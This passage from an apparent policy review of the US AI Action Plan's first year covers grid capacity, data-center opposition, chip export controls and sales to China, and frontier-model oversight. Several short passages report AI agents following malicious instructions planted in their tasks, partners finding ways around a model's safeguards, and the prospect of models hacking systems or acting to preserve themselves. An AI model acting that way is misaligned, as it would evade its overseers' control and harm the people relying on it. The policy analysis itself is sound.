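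The next step is to get more from existing lines, for example by replacing old wires with ones that carry more current. The plan also calls for large customers to manage their power use at critical times, which may be the best idea in the pillar. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so it has spare capacity most of the rest of the time. A data center that can pause some of its work during those hours of peak demand could connect without waiting for a new power plant. The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion for better wires and other transmission upgrades through the SPARK program. The Wilson Center found no evidence that utilities had yet delivered new capacity.

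For new supply, the plan favors "dispatchable" sources, which can run on demand. It names enhanced geothermal (which draws heat from deep rock), nuclear fission and nuclear fusion, although no fusion plant has ever supplied a grid. Its grid section doesn't name gas or coal, but both are dispatchable, and Executive Order 14318 names them. Solar, wind and batteries appear in neither text.

This preference has a reasonable basis, because data centers need power at night, when solar panels produce none. But batteries can also supply power on demand, and a solar farm with batteries takes far less time to build than a nuclear plant. The plan treats China's building as the standard to match but leaves out solar and wind, which make up most of the capacity China has added recently.

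The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, and the regional grid operators largely set the rules for connecting data centers. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that in June 2026 FERC found that the major operators' rules for large customers appeared inadequate for data centers. FERC ordered all six operators under its authority to justify their rules or change them. Most of Texas, which is second only to Pennsylvania in proposed data center capacity, is outside that authority.

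### Climate and electricity bills

The climate objection is mainly about gas. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that emissions from American power generation would rise by about 10 percent from their 2025 level if companies finished all the gas plants now planned for data center sites. The Ohio campus alone is due to get 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The administration rejects the premise, dismissing "radical climate dogma" in the plan's introduction. In the summer of 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted gas plants that serve only a data center from some rules on the pollution that causes acid rain.

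It addresses the objection about cost more seriously. When a utility builds lines and plants for a data center, it can spread the expense over all its customers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the new law prevents this by requiring developers to supply their own power and put up capital, so that people nearby see no increase in prices (ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026)). Agencies have yet to write the rules, and much will depend on how strictly they apply the requirement to supply power, because a data center that pays for all its own lines can still raise its neighbors' bills if it buys scarce electricity from the same market.

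### Chips, trades and security

The plan says little about chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidize them, and the plan tells the Commerce Department to seek a better return for taxpayers and drop "extraneous" conditions on the money. In August 2025 the government turned about $8.9 billion in subsidies for Intel into a stake of nearly 10 percent in the company. The stake could produce a return, but it also makes the government part-owner of a company whose competitors it subsidizes and regulates.

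Six actions cover training for electricians, air-conditioning technicians and other workers who build and run data centers. They include national skill standards, programs designed with employers, more apprenticeships and earlier introductions to the trades in middle and high schools. These workers are in short supply, but much of the work is temporary. The Ohio campus is supposed to create up to 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, so electricians who train for it will need other projects afterwards.

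The plan calls for data centers for military and intelligence agencies that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. NIST has published a draft that analyzes threats to AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has opened its first cloud system for secret nuclear data but has not published how much its staff use it.

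The remaining actions deal with attacks and failures. One would create a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure share warnings about AI-related threats. Others would add AI to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents, so that a security chief handling a compromised system consults the agency's AI chief. These measures are cheap and would help even if the rest of the pillar failed. The Wilson Center's account of the first year does not mention the warning-sharing center.

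### The building boom and its opponents

The audit found no completed data centers or delivered megawatts attributable to the plan. The Wilson Center blames this on the difficulty of building in America rather than on the administration, which is fair after only 13 months.

Companies are planning data centers on a huge scale. By September 2026 they had proposed 32.2 gigawatts in Pennsylvania, which has 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to the Berkeley figures in Gibbs's article. They won't build all of it, since developers often propose more sites than they need. Private money pays for most of this boom, which began before the plan. Construction at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, started in 2024. The vast majority of data centers are on private land, where developers mostly need approval from state and local authorities, so faster federal permits can have had only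 a small effect on them.

Local approval has become much harder to get. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports polling in which 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Liu and colleagues cite a count by the monitoring group Data Center Watch, which found that opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers in the first half of 2026, representing about $198 billion in planned investment.

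On November 3, 2026, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 outright bans. Officials have scheduled several special elections on similar restrictions through early 2027, according to Liu and colleagues. Opponents of data centers worry about utility bills, pollution, noise and water use. New Democratic governors in at least nine states also campaigned on pausing or restricting construction.

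The plan includes no action to win over people who live near these sites. The new permitting law does a little by offering local authorities technical help in assessing projects, but it also removes some state powers, such as the ability to challenge projects over water quality. Liu and colleagues report that the law could intensify the backlash. Developers have become more conciliatory. Amazon has stopped circulating non-disclosure agreements about pending projects, and Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer towns more benefits that residents can see, such as paved roads, a new school or a ballpark.

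## Pillar III: exports, export controls and the risks of frontier models

Pillar III aims to sell American AI to friendly countries and to deny adversaries the chips and tools they need to catch up. In principle, the two aims support each other, because allies that can buy American chips have less reason to buy Huawei's, and depending on American chips gives them more reason to enforce American rules about them. The aims conflict when the same country is both a good customer and a route to China, as several countries in Southeast Asia are. The pillar also covers dangerous uses of frontier models, which the plan divides between this pillar and Pillar I.

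### Selling the whole stack

America's AI Action Plan, in AGORA's copy, says that failing to meet foreign demand for AI would be an "unforced error" because countries would turn to America's rivals. Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed at the launch, created the American AI Exports Program to meet that demand. It works in four steps:

1. Companies form a consortium and propose a "full-stack" export package of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. They name the countries they want to sell to, who would own and run the data centers, and what federal help they want.
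2. The Commerce Department consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments and OSTP, then selects the packages that will get priority.
3. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates federal financing, such as loans from the Export-Import Bank or insurance against political risk from the Development Finance Corporation.
4. The consortium makes a deal with the foreign buyer. It still needs any export licenses that the law requires.

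The case for bundling is that chips alone don't tie a customer to American AI, since a data center full of Nvidia chips can run a Chinese open-weight model. But a government that wants American chips and a model trained in its own language may prefer to choose each component itself.

Commerce had received 78 applications by August 27, 2026, according to the Wilson Center, but had not publicly named a package. The Export-Import Bank had launched its ExportAI initiative, but the audit found no financing commitment tied to a selected package. In November, Commerce announced that it had chosen a first group of 33 packages. It also said that companies could apply from November 30 for help with specific export opportunities, as reported in Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

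If all 33 packages came from the 78 applications, more than four in ten succeeded, which is a lot for a program meant to set priorities. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A rich Gulf state can pay for its own data centers, so an American loan there probably changes little. The same loan could determine whether a poorer country chooses American technology when Huawei offers cheap credit. The number of packages does not show how many are for countries where a loan could make that difference.

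### Partners, and the bodies the plan distrusts

The plan proposes an "AI global alliance" whose members buy American technology and copy American export controls. The closest match is Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers. At its second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed an "AI Opportunity Statement", according to the Wilson Center. In August, the State Department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials among allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

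The new group has grown quickly, but a statement about opportunity is easy to sign. According to the Wilson Center, the summit's agenda covered infrastructure security, supply chains, data and common standards, but not the adoption of American export controls, which would cost members' companies sales to China.

The plan says that too many AI efforts at bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union have promoted burdensome rules, vague "codes of conduct" or standards shaped by Chinese companies. It calls for American diplomats to argue inside these bodies for rules that favor innovation, and doesn't recommend leaving any of them. Export controls would be agreed among smaller groups of countries. Kratsios took a harder line at the UN in September 2025, when he rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralized control over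 AI.

Working in small groups of countries makes sense for export controls, because China would never agree to a treaty that denied it chips, but it is a poor way to deal with risks that American and Chinese models share, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

### How the controls are meant to work

The plan's most inventive export control is checking where chips are. The time a chip takes to respond to a coded message from a trusted server limits how far away it can be, because signals can't travel faster than light. In optical fiber they cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within about 500 kilometers, since the signal has to travel both ways. A response from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. Nvidia has built software of this kind, but customers choose whether to install it. The method also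 can't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia over the internet.

The plan calls for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies and to check more often how buyers use their chips in places where smuggling is likely, especially where the department has no export officer.

The plan also recommends new export controls on the components of chipmaking machines, or "sub-systems". The United States and its allies restrict sales of the major machines but not of many of their components, so a Chinese toolmaker can import the parts and build its own machine. As of August 2026, the Wilson Center reported no major revision of the Biden-era controls on chipmaking equipment.

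American export controls fail if a Japanese or Dutch supplier makes the sale instead. Under the plan, the United States would ask allies not to "backfill" in this way and threaten those that do with the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs. Under the rule, the United States can claim authority over a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software. It used the rule in 2020 to stop Taiwanese factories from making advanced chips for Huawei. Secondary tariffs would tax an ally's exports to America because of what the ally sells to China. Both threats can work, but they also give allies a reason to remove American technology from their products, while the plan's export program is meant to get allies to use more of it.

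### Selling chips to China

The plan says that denying adversaries advanced computing power is a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". But the administration was already loosening its controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with earlier controls, but about a week before the plan came out it agreed to let them resume. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government got 25 percent of the revenue.

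In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, stopped refusing licenses for such chips by default and began to judge each application separately. Applicants had to show that the sale wouldn't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the product, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

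The scale became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released license records that are normally confidential. He used a power in the Export Control Reform Act, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) explains. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved 879,868. The largest buyers included:

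| Chinese company, with subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |

The Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies includes Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which got approval for 4,000 chips. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

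Defenders of the sales argue that a ban mostly helps Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure that had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in January that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best product. This is the plan's case for exports applied to China: if Chinese developers build on American chips, America keeps the revenue and the influence.

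Critics answer that the chips are still very good and that China has too few of them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, although his company competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips. Mast had introduced a bill to let Congress block such sales. The quantity supports the critics, since 880,000 H200s at about 700 watts each would draw more than 600 megawatts, as much as one of the world's larger AI data centers.

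The critics have the better case by the plan's own standard. The plan offers the full stack to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", which China is not. Dependence also gives the seller influence only if the buyer can't replace the product, and Beijing has been pressing its companies to switch to domestic chips. American chips could therefore cover China's shortfall while Huawei improves its own. It is unclear how much harm the licenses did, because the records list the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes cites a report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licenses.

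### Chips that China rents

The administration loosened controls on direct chip sales to China but tightened them on indirect routes. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license for advanced chips wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have used an 18-month gap in enforcement to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though Trump officials disputed that there was a gap.

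A November rule restricts access to rented computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a Chinese shopping app can still rent chips to recommend products.

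The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they report their activities there. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

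This is the closest the administration has come to the plan's proposals on diversion, and it addresses the weakness of location checks. It also puts the pillar's two aims in conflict. Singapore was one of the first countries to sign up to Pax Silica, and less than a year later it is on a list of places that can't be trusted with chips. It is also odd that BIS approved the sale of 75,000 chips to Alibaba for use in China, where American inspectors have little access, while a data center in Malaysia now needs permission to rent large amounts of computing to the same company. The best defense is that the chips for rent abroad may be newer and faster than the ones on sale.

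### What the plan says about frontier risk

The plan's most candid passage is in Pillar I, which calls the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood". Engineers know in general how a language model works but often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, so they can't reliably predict what it will do next. The plan recommends a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on three problems:

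- **Interpretability** is working out what happens inside a model.
- **Control** is keeping a system within limits even if it behaves badly.
- **Robustness** is making a model hard to trick.

The plan also proposes a hackathon in which academics look for flaws in AI systems, and test sites where researchers can try new systems in realistic settings.

The stated reason for the research is military, since a commander can't rely on a system that might behave unpredictably when lives are at stake. The plan doesn't discuss the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system, which is the main reason many safety researchers work on these problems. The research would be much the same for either reason, which may be why safety advocates liked the plan despite the omission. The Wilson Center's account of the first year doesn't mention the DARPA program, but it reports that the National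 Science Foundation has funded test sites in fields such as farming and disaster response.

Pillar III warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because American models are ahead, adversaries will later have systems with the same dangers. The plan therefore makes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, the lead agency for evaluating frontier models, working with their developers. CAISI should also check foreign models for backdoors, censorship and other hidden behavior.

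CAISI's best-known publications are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The Wilson Center lists later evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, done jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. These show that CAISI can test models regularly, but the audit found no public record of how agencies use the results, so there is no evidence yet that testing changes decisions. By the plan's own reasoning, the new dangers should appear in American models first, so publishing mostly on Chinese models fits the goal of winning the race better than it fits that reasoning.

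### Screening DNA orders

The biosecurity actions are the plan's most specific safety measures, but agencies have made the least visible progress on them. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and verifies the customer's identity. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers that do both, and would enforce that requirement rather than rely on suppliers' assurances.

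The plan also asks OSTP to set up a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Without one, a buyer refused by one company can go to another, or split an order among several so that no piece looks dangerous.

A 2024 framework still applies to federally funded life-science research, but it relies on suppliers attesting that they screen. The Wilson Center found no replacement with the enforcement that the plan requested, and no OSTP system for sharing customer information. A rule for thousands of laboratories would have to be public, so the government has probably failed to add the enforcement. Even a finished rule wouldn't cover privately funded buyers.

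### The orders of 2026

Policy on frontier models changed quickly once the models became better at hacking. In March 2026, Anthropic's leaders described their new Mythos model to the White House as an "unstoppable weapon", according to people the Wilson Center cites. In June, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards, the administration temporarily used export controls to limit foreigners' access to Mythos. The plan had proposed to control exports of chips and the machines that make them, and to sell American models to the world.

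The White House abruptly postponed the signing of an order on advanced AI in late May, after inviting executives to attend, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

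The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials finalized the framework in August but had not published it as of September 10. Keeping the test secret and the framework unpublished may be reasonable for a subject like hacking, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the testing is any good.

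A national security memorandum, also from June, told agencies to get advanced models faster, plan high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. It continues the plan's military and data-center proposals fairly directly.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the June 2 order changed US policy. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* presents it as a change of direction. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasizes continuity, because the order keeps to voluntary cooperation and rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also presents the order as a continuation of earlier policy, listing the Action Plan among the steps that led to it.

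Alston & Bird are right about the method, and the plan had already called for testing models with their developers. But the plan gave the lead to CAISI, a civilian body that publishes its findings, while the order never names CAISI and puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge. Commerce has only a consulting role, which the May draft had not included. Participation may also be less voluntary than it seems, since a company that declines knows that the government has already restricted one model. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis "AI Governance by Phone Call", as noted in Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

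On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so the change makes official documents harder to read. The Commerce Department's office for AI exports is now called the *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026), and the November chip rule refers to "SI semiconductors".

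The accord that Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, X and Nvidia released the same day has more substance. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of oversight, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026):

- controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use
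- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Vice President Vance presented the day's announcements as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. That preference comes straight from the plan, but the accord goes beyond the plan by treating the AI itself as a possible source of danger. It covers models that hack systems in ways nobody intended or act to preserve themselves, whereas the plan focused on threats from spies, criminals and terrorists. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves the companies to choose their own auditors and the government with no way to penalize them for ignoring the findings.
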